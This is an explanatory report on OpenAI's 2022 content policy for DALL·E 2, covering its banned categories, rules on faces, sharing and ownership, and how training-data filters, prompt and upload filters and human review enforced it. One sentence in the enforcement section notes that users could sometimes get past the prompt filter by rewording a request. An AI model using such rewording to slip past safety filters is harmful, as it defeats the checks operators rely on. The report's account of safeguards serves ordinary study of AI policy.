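# OpenAI's 2022 Content Policy for DALL·E 2

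## What DALL·E 2 users were forbidden to make

DALL·E 2 is an image generator that OpenAI introduced in April 2022. Users typed a description, called a prompt, and the system returned several new pictures to match, which OpenAI called generations. Users could also upload a picture and replace part of it, such as changing an orange in a bowl to an apple, or ask for variations on the whole image. The first DALL·E, from January 2021, made images of 256 by 256 pixels, while DALL·E 2 made images of 1,024 by 1,024, according to Platformer's *How DALL-E could power a creative revolution*. OpenAI reports on its product page, *DALL·E 2*, that evaluators in its tests preferred DALL·E 2 to the first version for photorealism 88.8% of the time.

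Users of DALL·E 2 had to accept a one-page content policy on what they could create, upload or share. It began by requiring images to be "G-rated", after the mildest US film rating, and then listed eleven categories of forbidden content.

The rules first applied to a small group of users, many of whom had ties to OpenAI. In February, the company had asked 23 outside researchers to look for flaws in the system, and one of their main suggestions was to start with trusted users only, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). OpenAI took the advice and ran an invitation-only research preview from April to July, limited to 400 people. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Why is OpenAI slow in releasing its innovation to public*, they were 200 OpenAI employees, a few researchers, ten creatives and 165 "company friends", who included board members, some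 Microsoft staff, and friends and family of employees. OpenAI said that with so few users, people could still review the images and study how the tool might be misused.

OpenAI later gave a smaller number, "200 artists, researchers, and trusted users" at the start, in a timeline at the end of *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). The two figures are consistent if OpenAI left its own staff out of the second, though it did not say so. The live page also dates the preview to March 2022, which appears to be a mistake, since an archived copy (OpenAI, 2022) and the body of the post both give April.

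On 18 May, Jang (2022) announced in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that OpenAI would give access to up to 1,000 more people a week, all bound by the content policy. On 20 July the company moved to a paid beta and planned to admit up to a million people from its waitlist, according to *Surreal or too real?*, an NPR report carried by Michigan Public.

### Three documents, and the copies that survive

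More than one set of rules applied to new users. The content policy dealt with images. Separate terms of use formed the contract. They covered payment and ownership, made compliance with the content policy a condition of using the pictures, and separately banned using DALL·E in ways that might harm a person or infringe their rights. The content policy referred users to a third document for posting images on social media. A later copy of that document, OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy*, deals mostly with the company's text models. It tells users to check each generation by hand before sharing it, and not to share anything that breaks the content policy "or that may offend others", a looser test than most of the eleven categories.

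The fullest copy of the content policy comes from Robert Grimm, a researcher at Charles University in the Czech Republic who got access to DALL·E 2 in late July 2022. An appendix to his *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (2026) reproduces the policy and the terms as they stood on 20 July 2022, the day the beta opened. OpenAI revised the policy on 19 September. The changes Grimm describes concern disclosure and the rights of others and do not affect the eleven categories.

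*DALL·E 2 Prompt Engineering Guide*, a fan-made manual by the Discord users rendo1 and luc, contains an older copy of the whole list. The guide is undated, but its links suggest late May 2022 or later, and its summary of the rules still includes a ban on commercial use, which OpenAI lifted when the beta opened. The copy therefore very probably dates from the last two months of the preview. Its eleven definitions match Grimm's word for word, so OpenAI evidently carried the list into the beta unchanged.

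Neither copy is the April text. A third source from the preview, *Computer says no* by the Mozilla fellow Bogdana Rakova, gives the same eleven headings, except that it has "adult" where the other two have "sexual". OpenAI may have renamed the category, or Rakova may have paraphrased it (the company's product page also uses "adult" in its summary). A newsletter from the April launch, Year 2049's *DALL·E 2*, reported that the system would not make violent, adult or political images, and linked to the policy. The political ban therefore seems to date from the launch, but the April wording remains uncertain, and the definitions below are those of 20 July.

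### The "G-rated" rule

The first rule barred users from trying to create, upload or share images that were "not G-rated or that could cause harm". Rakova explains that a G rating from the Motion Picture Association, the US film industry's trade body, means that a film is suitable for children.

An image could break the rule either by being unsuitable for a child or by being capable of causing harm. The rule also covered attempts, so a user could break it with a prompt that produced nothing. Because it covered uploading and sharing, it applied to images that DALL·E 2 had not made and to what people did with the images it did make.

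OpenAI defined neither "G-rated" nor "harm" in the policy. Rakova asked what the company meant by harm, who suffers it and who decides, but OpenAI had not addressed these questions there. The film rating was not much more helpful, because users had to guess the rating of an image before it existed, whereas film raters watch a finished film.

It is also unclear whether the eleven categories were the whole rule or only examples. Grimm argues that the categories elaborate on the command, because the command is in bold and the categories are bold headings beneath it. That seems right, but the categories may not cover everything the command forbids. For example, Michigan Public printed a DALL·E 2 image of a man holding a martini, in the style of Picasso. It fits none of the eleven categories, but it is unclear whether it is G-rated.

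### The eleven categories

| Category | What the policy named, in paraphrase |
|---|---|
| Hate | Hateful symbols, negative stereotypes, likening certain groups to animals or objects, and anything else that promotes hatred of people for their identity |
| Harassment | Mocking, threatening or bullying one person |
| Violence | Violent acts, and other people's suffering or humiliation |
| Self-harm | Suicide, cutting, eating disorders and other attempts to hurt oneself |
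| Sexual | Nudity, sex acts, sexual services, and anything else meant to arouse |
| Shocking | Bodily fluids, rude gestures and other crude subjects likely to upset or repel people |
| Illegal activity | Taking drugs, stealing, vandalism and anything else against the law |
| Deception | Major conspiracies, and events connected with major geopolitical events still under way |
| Political | Politicians, ballot boxes, protests, and anything else that people might use to campaign or to sway the political process |
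| Public and personal health | Treating, preventing, diagnosing or passing on disease, and people who are unwell |
| Spam | Bulk content that nobody asked for |

Several entries on the list, though not all, ban a subject whatever the picture is for. The "violence" entry bans showing suffering in a war memorial as well as in a threat. The "public and personal health" entry bans any picture of a sick person, and the "self-harm" entry has no exception for a poster advertising a helpline.

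"Spam", by contrast, depends on how an image is distributed. A drawing of a frog in a hat becomes spam when somebody sends it to a million strangers, so a user cannot break this rule by typing a prompt, and a reviewer cannot detect a breach by looking at the image. "Harassment" depends on both the content and its use. The same unflattering cartoon might be a birthday joke or part of a bullying campaign, depending on who receives it and why.

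The political entry mixes both approaches, naming three subjects (politicians, ballot boxes and protests) and a use (campaigning or influencing the political process). It covers any picture that "may be used" in that way, whatever the user intends. Almost any picture could qualify. For example, photographs of closed factories have appeared in many election leaflets.

"Deception" is the oddest of the eleven because its definition is much narrower than its heading. The policy named only conspiracies and events tied to current geopolitics, though Platformer took the entry to cover images "intended to deceive", as most readers would. NPR gave two examples of the disinformation that OpenAI feared: fabricated images of the war in Ukraine, and realistic images of natural disasters that never happened. The definition covers the war images, but it covers a fake disaster only if the disaster has some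 geopolitical side. Otherwise, only the general words about harm would apply. The definition also leaves out forged receipts and fake product photographs. In one respect it is broader than the heading, since it includes an honest illustration for an article about Ukraine, which depicts a current geopolitical event without deceiving anybody.

Users had to decide for themselves what some of these rules covered. The guide by rendo1 and luc reproduces the ban on vandalism but, a few pages later, recommends "graffiti art" as a style and notes that "spray-painted onto a wall" gives more accurate results. They presumably took the ban to cover pictures of someone committing vandalism, but not pictures in a graffiti style. That reading is sensible, but the policy doesn't confirm it.

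### Three invented prompts

Three made-up prompts show how the July text applies to ordinary requests. These are interpretations of the text, not recorded refusals, and OpenAI's filters may well have treated the prompts differently.

The prompt "suffragettes marching through London in 1910, oil painting" would have broken the rules, even though the scene is suitable for children and the event is over a century old. A suffrage march is a protest, and the policy listed protests with no exception for history. The picture would have been forbidden even if the listed subjects were only examples of content that might influence politics. Women won the vote long ago, but campaigners for many causes still borrow suffragette imagery, and the policy required only that somebody might use the picture that way. The "deception" entry would not have applied, because it covered only events still under way.

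"A nurse giving a child a vaccination, watercolour" is the clearest case of the three, because vaccination prevents disease and the policy named prevention. The user cannot make the argument about examples, because the health entry has no closing phrase about purpose or effect. The entry applied equally to a clinic that wanted a friendly picture for its waiting room and to someone illustrating a leaflet against vaccines.

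The policy explicitly listed nudity, which would cover "a reclining nude in the style of Titian". But the entry ends with content "otherwise meant to arouse sexual excitement", and the word "otherwise" suggests that OpenAI listed nudity because it assumed that nudity arouses. A user might argue that a Renaissance pastiche is not meant to arouse. This argument is better than the one about the march, because "meant to" depends on intention, unlike "may be used". Even if it succeeded, the opening rule would still require the image to be G-rated, and a film with a comparable nude could hardly be sure of a G rating.

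### The reasons OpenAI gave

OpenAI explained only one rule in the policy, a ban on uploading realistic faces, which it imposed to prevent deepfakes (fabricated but lifelike pictures of real people). It gave no reasons for the eleven categories. A central complaint of Grimm's is that OpenAI issued commands without justifying them or considering a picture's context. Users had to look for explanations in what the company published elsewhere or told reporters.

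The product page presents the policy under the heading "Curbing misuse". In July 2022, OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* listed the company's safety work during the preview, including steps to reduce the risk of people using DALL·E for deceptive content. That aim helps explain the policy's rule about geopolitical events, but not its ban on pictures of sick people.

Joanne Jang, the product manager for DALL·E, came closest to explaining the political rule when she spoke to NPR as the beta opened. She said that the company was still refining its content rules. NPR's report then describes the bans on ballot boxes, protests and images that might influence the political process, and on depictions of real people, before quoting her as saying there were "a lot of unknown unknowns" that OpenAI wanted to understand better. Her remark fits the slow widening of access at least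 as well as it fits any particular rule, because she next talked about inviting more people as the company gained confidence. She gave NPR no reason for singling out protests.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's head of policy research, took a similar line, telling Vox that "there's a lot you can't predict" before real people use a system. He also gave a less cautious reason for releasing DALL·E 2 when they did, which was that some researchers could see rivals catching up. During the preview, the company told Platformer that it was watching how people used the tool and would adapt the tool and the policy as necessary.

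On this account the subject bans were a provisional precaution. They also had a practical advantage that OpenAI did not spell out. A company that sees only a prompt and a picture can tell that the picture shows a protest, but not how the picture will be used. However, the bans also covered uses that OpenAI was glad to advertise. In the same NPR interview, Jang described surgeons who had used DALL·E 2 to show patients how their bodies might look after an operation. The health entry prohibited such images if the operation was to treat a disease.

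## Rules on faces, sharing and ownership, and how they changed in 2022

Besides the eleven categories, OpenAI set rules on what early users of DALL·E 2 could do with pictures. rendo1 and luc list three in their guide: users had to acknowledge that the pictures they shared were AI-generated, could not upload images of any person to modify them, and could not use images commercially. OpenAI also asked users not to share photorealistic generated faces, whether or not the person existed. By early November, users could share such faces, upload photographs of people who had consented, and own and sell the pictures they generated.

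### The rule about realistic faces

OpenAI's own statement of the rule on sharing faces is hard to find, but an early user, Swimmer963, mentioned the rule in a review on the forum LessWrong. *What DALL-E 2 can and cannot do* said that DALL·E 2 kept adding photorealistic faces Swimmer963 had not asked for, and that the terms and conditions required those images to stay private.

A reader of the review looked through the public terms and found no such rule. The closest was a sentence telling users not to upload images of people without their consent, which protects real people but doesn't cover invented ones. Someone with access replied that the guidance was in a Google document OpenAI had sent with their approval email. They thought OpenAI's public link to its sharing guidelines had once led to the same document, but it no longer did.

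OpenAI most likely put the rule on faces in a sharing document for preview users and never in the content policy. When the company lifted the rule in June, it said it was "updating our sharing policy", according to a thread on its developer forum, *New DALL-E content sharing policy*. Neither the live version of OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy* nor an older, undated copy mentions faces, but a copy made after June would have lacked the rule anyway.

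Sources also disagree about whether the rule forbade generating faces or only sharing them. Jang, writing for OpenAI on 18 May, described a request not to share realistic faces, and a tester, Patrick Clair, wrote that OpenAI had decided it was safe "to start sharing images containing realistic faces". The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* (2022) includes Clair's post but reports that OpenAI had previously blocked the system from generating faces at all. That can't be right, since Swimmer963 was getting faces without asking for them.

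The confusion may come from a separate limit on generating real people's faces, whereas the sharing rule covered invented people too. On its product page, OpenAI says it used "advanced techniques" to prevent photorealistic faces of real individuals. Swimmer963 seems to have run into this limit when asking for screenshots from a second season of the television series *Firefly*. The lead looked almost like the actor Nathan Fillion, and was the same in all ten images, but was clearly someone else. In early June, Platformer noticed that DALL·E 2 seemed to blur most faces slightly.

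It is less clear whether users were free to ignore the request. Jang wrote that OpenAI had "asked" them not to share faces, which sounds voluntary. But in its June notice, OpenAI said it would now "permit" sharing, and Swimmer963 had treated the rule as binding. Either way, users who wanted to keep their access had good reason to comply.

### The changes by date

OpenAI announced several of the changes by email. The forum thread reproduces the June notice, and the website Nono.MA (2022) reproduces the September and November emails. OpenAI announced the paid beta in a public post, *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022), and a spokesperson later told VentureBeat why the company had granted commercial rights at that point. One of the user numbers comes from Silicon Republic's *OpenAI lets DALL-E users upload and edit people's faces* (2022).

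| Date in 2022 | Change | OpenAI's reason | Users and images | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 May | The request not to share photorealistic faces continues | Biases inherited from the training data | Up to 1,000 new users a week; over 3 million images so far | Jang |
| 21 June | Users may share photorealistic faces; DALL·E refuses uploads with realistic faces; the block on prominent political figures widens to all public figures | Less risk of deceptive content | "Low thousands" of users in early June | *New DALL-E content sharing policy*; Platformer |
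| 20 July | Paid beta opens; commercial use allowed | Creators wanted full usage rights | 1 million people to be invited over the coming weeks | OpenAI; VentureBeat |
| 19 September | Users may upload faces again, with consent | Requests from users; better filters and detection | More than 1 million users by the end of August | Nono.MA; Silicon Republic |
| 28 September | Waitlist removed | Safety systems improved through real-world use | More than 1.5 million users; over 2 million images a day | OpenAI |
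| Early November | Users own their generations | Better safety systems | Over 4 million images a day | Nono.MA; Grimm |

The date of the June change is inferred from two reports. Vice wrote that the email went out on a Tuesday, and Clair's post about a decision made "today" is dated Tuesday 21 June. On 23 June, the programmer Simon Willison still wrote on his blog that OpenAI asked users not to share made-up people with visible faces.

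The table follows the posts OpenAI published at the time, and an archived copy of OpenAI's September timeline matches them. The live version of the timeline misdates the preview. It also puts the phase of 1,000 new users a week in April and the beta in June, each a month too early.

OpenAI's reasons for the face rule were not quite consistent. In May, OpenAI defended it as a precaution against bias. Jang wrote that the company was still working to understand the biases DALL·E had inherited, had asked users to flag problematic images, and believed the practice had limited harm. Five weeks later, OpenAI dropped the rule and cited only its new measures against deception. Those measures stop users from faking photographs of celebrities, but they don't address biases such as drawing every firefighter as a white man.

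OpenAI didn't address bias until July, when it began adjusting how DALL·E handled prompts about a person whose race or gender the user had not specified. According to OpenAI's post on the technique, users in an internal evaluation were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. Users had been able to share realistic faces for about four weeks before OpenAI introduced this, its main remedy for the bias problem it had named in May. Perhaps the company had come to see deception as the greater danger, but it didn't explain the switch.

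The Decoder raised a different worry about the June change, that a realistic face can mislead people even if it isn't famous. It said the policy's "deception" category would probably forbid, for example, photographs of fictional children in a war zone. That seems right for a current war, since the category covered major ongoing geopolitical events, but it would not have covered a realistic portrait of an invented crime victim.

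### Consent and uploaded photographs

OpenAI's oldest known rule on uploads, which the LessWrong reader quoted, was "Do not upload images of people without their consent". Platformer described the same rule in early June. Grimm's copy of the July policy repeats the sentence with "including public figures" added at the end. In the September email, OpenAI told users that the policy "still" prevented such uploads.

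The policy's sentence about consent stayed much the same throughout 2022, but its rules on face uploads changed. OpenAI tightened the upload filter (the software that refuses pictures users submit) in June. By 20 July the policy said that, to prevent deepfakes, OpenAI was for now prohibiting uploads of all realistic faces, even the user's own and even with consent. OpenAI deleted this passage on 19 September, the same day that it loosened the filter to let face uploads return. It had very probably added the passage in June, since the passage describes the June measure.

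This may also explain why rendo1 and luc reported a stricter rule than Platformer did. Their guide says that users could not upload images of "any person" for modification, with no exception for consent. If they wrote it between 21 June and 20 July, their summary of the new passage was fair but loose, since a picture of a person need not show a face. If they wrote it earlier, they probably left out the words about consent. The guide very probably dates from the last two months of the preview, so either explanation is possible.

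For three months, the temporary ban stopped people from uploading even photographs of themselves, though nobody was better placed to consent. In the September email, OpenAI wrote that many users missed trying out outfits and hairstyles on themselves and editing the backgrounds of family photos. Filmmakers wanted to edit scenes with people in them, and OpenAI again mentioned a surgeon who used DALL·E with his patients.

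Software can detect a face in a photograph, but it can't determine whether the person consented to the photograph's use. When OpenAI lifted the ban, it went back to relying on users' honesty, plus what it called "new detection and response techniques to stop misuse". It also said it had made its filters better at rejecting sexual, political and violent content. Those filters would catch the worst deepfakes, but not a fully clothed picture of a user's former partner at a party he never attended. The consent rule forbade that picture, but OpenAI would have had trouble detecting the violation.

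Gizmodo reported that users also remained barred from uploading images they had no legal right to use. The policy required this right in addition to consent from the people pictured. A wedding photographer who owns the copyright in a portrait, for example, may not have the couple's permission to alter it, and the couple may be happy with a change that the photographer opposes.

### Public figures

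Before June, OpenAI's rules on famous people were mostly about politics. The "political" category named politicians, and the software rejected prompts only for prominent political figures. Platformer found no rule against trying to make images of other public figures, so a user could ask for a film star, even if the result came out blurred or subtly wrong.

On 21 June OpenAI widened the block to "any public figures, including celebrities". By 20 July the content policy also prohibited attempts to create images of public figures, just as the "G-rated" rule covered attempts. OpenAI kept this rule when it allowed face uploads again in September. Users could then upload a picture of a consenting friend, but could not ask for an actor by name, even for a harmless cartoon.

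OpenAI did not define "public figure" in the policy. In the forum thread on the June notice, one user asked about dead people, such as Napoleon and Elvis, and about "edge cases, like King Tut or the Mona Lisa". Another replied that imitations of historical figures would be much harder to police if OpenAI allowed them, and preferred that DALL·E work only from descriptions of features. In a third post, a user objected that images of people have many benign uses and that the potential for abuse lies in "intent and context". On a plain reading, Napoleon was both a public figure and a politician, and the July text has no exception for the dead. It is less clear whether the Mona Lisa's sitter counts as a public figure, because she is famous only from the painting.

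Prompts could also identify a person by title instead of name. In the same post of 23 June, Willison described asking for "The pope on a bicycle leading a bicycle race through Paris" and getting a man in papal dress seen from behind. He thought this was one of the tricks DALL·E sometimes used with famous people, though he allowed that the words about leading a race might have produced the angle. The title usually identifies one living person at any given time, so the prompt probably broke the rule OpenAI had announced two days earlier. However, the picture shows no face and would be unlikely to deceive anyone.

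### Disclosure and the watermark

Users had to disclose the role of AI from the preview onwards. The July text required them to "clearly indicate" that an image was AI-generated, or which parts of it were, by crediting OpenAI whenever they shared it, "whether in public or private". Read literally, this applied even to texting an image to a friend.

The content policy then referred users to the sharing policy for details, but the two do not agree. In both surviving copies of the sharing policy, OpenAI tells users to attribute content to their own name or company, and to indicate that it is AI-generated in a way nobody could reasonably miss or misunderstand. A user could satisfy both policies with a caption such as "made by Ana Ruiz with OpenAI's DALL·E". The policies probably differ because OpenAI wrote the sharing policy mainly for its text models. OpenAI reworded the disclosure rule in the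 content policy on 19 September.

DALL·E also put a watermark of coloured squares in the bottom right corner of its pictures, according to Creative Bloq. In an early forum post, *So many questions about DALL-E 2*, someone still waiting for access asked whether users had to keep the squares. They had found nothing explicit in the content policy beyond the duty to disclose. OpenAI later said on a help page, *DALL·E*, that users could remove the watermark. That page also mentions the programming interface that OpenAI opened in November, so it doesn't show what the company allowed in the spring.

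The squares were a weak form of disclosure because viewers who had not seen them before would not know what they meant, and cropping the image removed them. The written credit was more effective, but it worked only if the user included it and everyone who later copied the picture kept it.

### Selling and owning the pictures

OpenAI lifted its ban on commercial use when the preview ended on 20 July. Users could then reprint, sell and merchandise their pictures, including those they had made during the preview. According to OpenAI, users were planning illustrations for children's books, art for newsletters, characters for games and storyboards for films. OpenAI also began charging that day. Users got 50 free credits in their first month and 15 each month after that, and could buy 115 more for $15. Each credit covered one prompt, which produced four images, so a paid image cost about three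 cents.

Users could sell the pictures they generated, but according to Grimm's copy of the July terms, OpenAI owned them, even those made from an uploaded picture. Users kept ownership of their prompts and uploads. OpenAI gave users exclusive rights to reproduce and display their generated pictures, and promised not to resell them or assert copyright against users or their customers. These rights and promises applied only if the user followed the terms and the content policy. Users who broke either would "lose rights to use Generations", although OpenAI would first give written notice and a reasonable chance to fix the violation, unless it was clearly illegal or abusive.

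Suppose that an illustrator sold a DALL·E picture of a fox for a book cover in August, then typed a forbidden prompt about a street protest in October. The clause did not limit the loss of rights to the offending picture, so on its wording she could have lost the right to use the fox picture as well. The publisher was also at risk, because OpenAI's promise not to assert copyright against her customers depended on her compliance. She would have had a chance to fix the problem, but it is unclear how she could have fixed a prompt she had already typed. OpenAI might have accepted an apology and the deletion of the protest picture. It seems unlikely that it would have taken action over the fox picture, though a publisher's lawyer would still have noticed the risk.

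OpenAI's ownership terms were unusual. Quartz noted in late September that Midjourney, a rival image generator, told users "you own all assets you create". It added that serious artists would probably avoid Photoshop if using it let Adobe own their work or revoke their rights to it. Quartz mentioned that users could lose their rights but left out that they would first get notice and a chance to fix the breach, which made the terms sound somewhat harsher than they were.

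It is doubtful that OpenAI could have enforced its ownership of the images. Practice Source's *DALL·E goes commercial, but what about copyright?*, a legal commentary from the summer of 2022, noted that OpenAI based its claim on contract and avoided saying that it held copyright. According to the commentary, the prevailing legal view was that such images had no copyright. Britain was a possible exception, since its law gives copyright in a computer-generated work to whoever made the arrangements for it, arguably the user. That would explain why the terms had users "make any necessary assignments" to OpenAI, which would transfer any copyright they did acquire.

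Grimm concludes that in the United States, without copyright, OpenAI could not have sent a takedown notice to a website that hosted a forbidden picture, and would have had to seek a court order for breach of contract. A contract binds only the people who agree to it, so it would not have bound a stranger who copied the picture from the illustrator's website.

In early November, OpenAI gave up its claim to own users' pictures. It emailed users that they now had "full ownership rights" on top of their existing rights to use and sell the pictures, and on 4 November OpenAI withdrew the separate DALL·E terms. It wrote that it could make the change because better safety systems had reduced users' ability to generate content that broke the policy. This makes some sense if the ownership clause was there to let OpenAI withdraw bad pictures, since the clause mattered less once the system made fewer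 of them.

The explanation works only for new pictures. OpenAI's customer support told Grimm that the new terms also applied to old ones, and he objects that better filters in November could not make a picture from July safer. He suspects that competition played a part, but calls this speculation. His objection about the filters is sound, but OpenAI may have decided that separate ownership rules for old and new pictures were not worth the trouble.

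The transfer was still conditional. In its general terms of 14 March 2023, OpenAI (2023) assigned users all its "right, title and interest" in what its services produced, but "subject to your compliance with these Terms". Unlike the July clause, the passage doesn't specify what happens if someone breaks the rules after receiving a picture. If the illustrator did so, her lawyer could argue that she already owned the picture of the fox. She could not have argued this under the earlier terms, because OpenAI owned the picture all along.

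## How OpenAI enforced the policy

OpenAI began enforcing the content policy by choosing which pictures to train DALL·E 2 on. Once the system was running, software checked prompts and uploads. Other software looked for violations in the pictures users generated, and human reviewers judged what it flagged. Users who broke the rules could lose their accounts. OpenAI described its choice of training pictures in detail but said much less about the other measures.

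### Filtering the training data

OpenAI trained DALL·E 2 on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. In a June 2022 post, OpenAI explained that it had removed images of graphic violence and sexual content before training. Otherwise the model would have learned to make such pictures on request, and might have produced them even for innocent prompts.

There were too many images to sort by hand, so OpenAI trained classifiers, programs that sort images into categories. It wrote a specification for each category and gathered a few hundred images that did and didn't fit. It then had people label more images, mainly ones the classifier was likely to get wrong.

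Some of the pictures given to labellers were ones the classifier had already marked as violent or sexual. OpenAI set it to catch nearly everything, which caused many false alarms, so most of what the labellers saw was harmless. Their corrections reduced the false alarms but couldn't reveal the bad pictures the classifier was missing. To find those, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of the classifier on different portions of the labelled data and noted which known violent or sexual pictures they tended to miss. It then searched the unlabelled collection for similar-looking images and had people label those too.

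When OpenAI ran the finished classifiers over the whole dataset, it deliberately removed too much rather than too little, because it reasoned that teaching a model something new later would be much easier than making it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and OpenAI said that most of the removed pictures did not violate the content policy.

OpenAI tested the filters by training one version of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, on the full data and another on the filtered data. The filtered version "generally produced less explicit or graphic content" when prompted for such content. OpenAI did not report how often the filtered version still produced explicit images, or make the same comparison for DALL·E 2 in its report.

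### Why the filters removed women

The GLIDE test also showed that filtering could skew images further towards men. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more men than women, but the filtered model produced almost only men. OpenAI suggested that pictures of women on the internet may be sexualised more often than pictures of men, and that the classifiers themselves may have been biased. Either would lead the filters to discard more pictures of women.

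OpenAI checked by counting words in the captions before and after filtering. The word "woman" had become 14% less frequent and "man" only 6% less. If the captions had mentioned women and men equally often at first, women's share of the mentions would have fallen from 50% to about 48%. That drop seems too small to turn a mixed group of chief executives into an almost entirely male one. The losses may have been larger for certain kinds of pictures, or the model may have amplified a small imbalance. OpenAI called the word count only a proxy for bias.

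OpenAI corrected for this by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. Its example was a dataset of half cats and half dogs, from which a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. This leaves two cats for every dog. If each remaining dog counts double, the model learns as though there were still equal numbers of each.

Real pictures don't divide so neatly, so OpenAI trained another classifier to estimate the weights. It showed this classifier images drawn equally from the original and filtered datasets and had it predict which dataset each came from. The weight of an image was

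P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image),

the estimated probability that the image came from the original data, divided by the probability that it came from the filtered data. An image with an 80% chance of coming from the original data gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. In other words, it looks like a kind of picture that the filters had made four times rarer.

OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier weak so that it would detect broad types of picture rather than relearn the filters' decisions. A perfect classifier would have identified exactly which images the filters removed and given all the remaining images the same weight, making it useless here.

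After reweighting, the drop for "woman" shrank from 14% to about 1%, while "man" went from a 6% drop to a rise of about 1%. (OpenAI's sentence lists the two words in the reverse order, but its earlier figures show which is which.) The fine-tuned model also behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the biased examples OpenAI had found. Reweighting corrected only the bias that filtering had added, and the unfiltered model already tended to depict chief executives as men.

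For its next model, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent imagery and added narrower ones for material such as graphic sexualisation, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). It said this gave it more training data and reduced the model's bias against generating women. The broader filtering used in 2022 therefore seems to have had drawbacks that reweighting did not fully remove.

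### What the other categories relied on

In the June post, OpenAI described filters on its training data for only two of the policy's eleven categories, violence and sexual content. These filters would have caught some pictures in other categories, since a gory image might also count as "shocking" or "self-harm". OpenAI implies on its product page that it also filtered hateful images, but it doesn't mention them in the much more specific June post.

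The evidence on hate symbols is clearer for later systems. In November 2022, OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* promised developers "filters for hate symbols and gore", though these may have screened users' requests rather than training data. By 2023, OpenAI was removing images of some hate symbols from DALL·E 3's training data.

DALL·E 2 had therefore very probably learned from many pictures of politicians, protests and hospital patients, and could draw them. To stop users from making such pictures, OpenAI had to detect either the request or the resulting picture. Removing these subjects from the training data would also have made the model worse at drawing permitted ones, because a crowd of protesters looks much like a crowd of football supporters. Filtering the training data could not have prevented spam or harassment, which depend on how people use a picture.

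A daily limit gave some protection against mass production during the preview. The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer* listed limits on the number of images as a safety measure, whereas NPR's report for Michigan Public attributed the cap to the strain on OpenAI's servers. NPR reported a limit of 50 images a day, while Platformer reported 50 requests a day, each producing six to ten images. Platformer's version fits the early totals better. At 50 images a day, the 400 preview users could have made only about 840,000 images in the six weeks to mid-May, but they made over three million. OpenAI dropped the daily limit when it introduced paid credits.

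### The prompt filter and the upload filter

OpenAI said on its product page that it would not generate an image if its filters found that a user's prompt or upload "may violate" the policy.

In June 2022 Platformer reported that OpenAI kept a block list of keywords, and gave "shooting" as an example. A list like this runs quickly and takes little computing power, but it can't distinguish a shooting from a shooting star. Grimm found that in August users on Reddit and GitHub still assumed the filter was a word list. His own experiments suggested something more sophisticated, probably a language model derived from OpenAI's GPT-3.

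AlexTully's forum thread *Dall-E 2 false positives for content violations* supports both accounts. One user traced the refusal of a harmless scene in a Japanese town to the single word "pachinko", a gambling game, as one would expect from a block list. Another user could generate a monkey on a skateboard and the Taj Mahal made of cheese, but got a warning for "a monkey on a skateboard made of cheese". A list of single words can't explain that warning, because every word in the prompt had already passed. The warning could have been a malfunction, since others in the thread described a period when the system flagged everything, including its own suggested prompts.

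OpenAI most likely used both a block list and a classifier, as it did for DALL·E 3. The company said that DALL·E 3's block lists drew on its work on DALL·E 2, and that separate classifiers screened users' messages.

OpenAI published neither the DALL·E 2 list nor the filter's error rate. In a help-centre FAQ, it wrote that it had built the filter "to err on the side of caution", which resulted in more false positives, and that it was working to reduce them. Someone apparently from OpenAI agreed in the forum thread that a more transparent filter would be much better for users. But publishing the list would have made the filter easier to evade. Even without the list, users could sometimes get past the filter by rewording a request.

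The upload filter addressed a problem that filtering the training data could not. A model trained on few explicit images may be bad at generating them, but without an upload filter, a user could still upload an explicit photograph and edit only the background. OpenAI disclosed little about this filter beyond its treatment of realistic faces, which changed twice in 2022. In July, OpenAI said it had made the filters for prompts and uploads more accurate while "still allowing creative expression", but gave no measurements.

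OpenAI's product page mentions no filter that checked DALL·E 2's finished pictures before users saw them. If a prompt passed the prompt filter but produced a forbidden picture, OpenAI apparently relied on monitoring to catch it afterwards. The company added classifiers for finished images with DALL·E 3. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, its current system checks the request, any uploaded image and the finished picture before showing the picture to the user.

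### Monitoring and human review

OpenAI said it had "automated and human monitoring systems" to guard against misuse. It did not explain what the automated systems looked for or whether they examined every image. In the May announcement, Jang reported how many "downloaded or publicly shared images" the system had flagged. OpenAI may have concentrated on these kinds of images, since they could do the most harm.

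According to Grimm's copy of the July terms, a person might review a user's prompts and uploads, for example if the system had flagged a generation as sensitive. The reviewer might work for an outside contractor anywhere in the world. OpenAI told users not to submit anything they did not want others to see, including personal data. Users could email OpenAI's support team to ask it to delete their uploads.

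This warning was hard to reconcile with OpenAI's decision in September to let people upload family photographs again. A photograph of an identifiable relative is personal data in the ordinary sense, and the July terms remained in force until November, so a user who followed them strictly could have uploaded few family photographs.

OpenAI also relied on users to report violations. In the policy, it asked them to email its support team, and said it would investigate and might terminate the offender's account. Users could report misuse that software might miss, such as a cartoon sent to humiliate a classmate.

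By late September, after access had widened, users were making over two million images a day. Grimm argues that human reviewers could have checked no more than a small sample. At five seconds an image, checking two million would take about 350 reviewers working eight-hour days without a break. OpenAI did not disclose how many reviewers it had.

### The May 2022 figures

Jang's announcement of 18 May contained OpenAI's most specific figures on enforcement. Users had made over three million images. OpenAI's systems had flagged less than 0.05% of the images that users had downloaded or publicly shared, and human reviewers had confirmed that about 30% of the flagged images violated the policy, "leading to an account deactivation".

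The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 is pretty compliant* applied these rates to all three million images. That gives 1,500 flagged images, of which 30%, or 450, broke the policy. But the 0.05% referred only to downloaded or shared images, and OpenAI did not say how many of those there were. The answer depends heavily on that missing number:

| Share of the three million images that users downloaded or shared (hypothetical) | Flagged, at most | Confirmed violations, at most |
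|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,500 | 450 |
| 50% | 750 | 225 |
| 10% | 150 | 45 |

The 450 is therefore an upper limit, but an approximate one, because OpenAI said "over" three million and "about" 30%. Users got up to ten pictures for each prompt and probably kept only a few, so the true figure may have been far lower. Whatever the total, fewer than about 15 in every 100,000 downloaded or shared images were confirmed violations.

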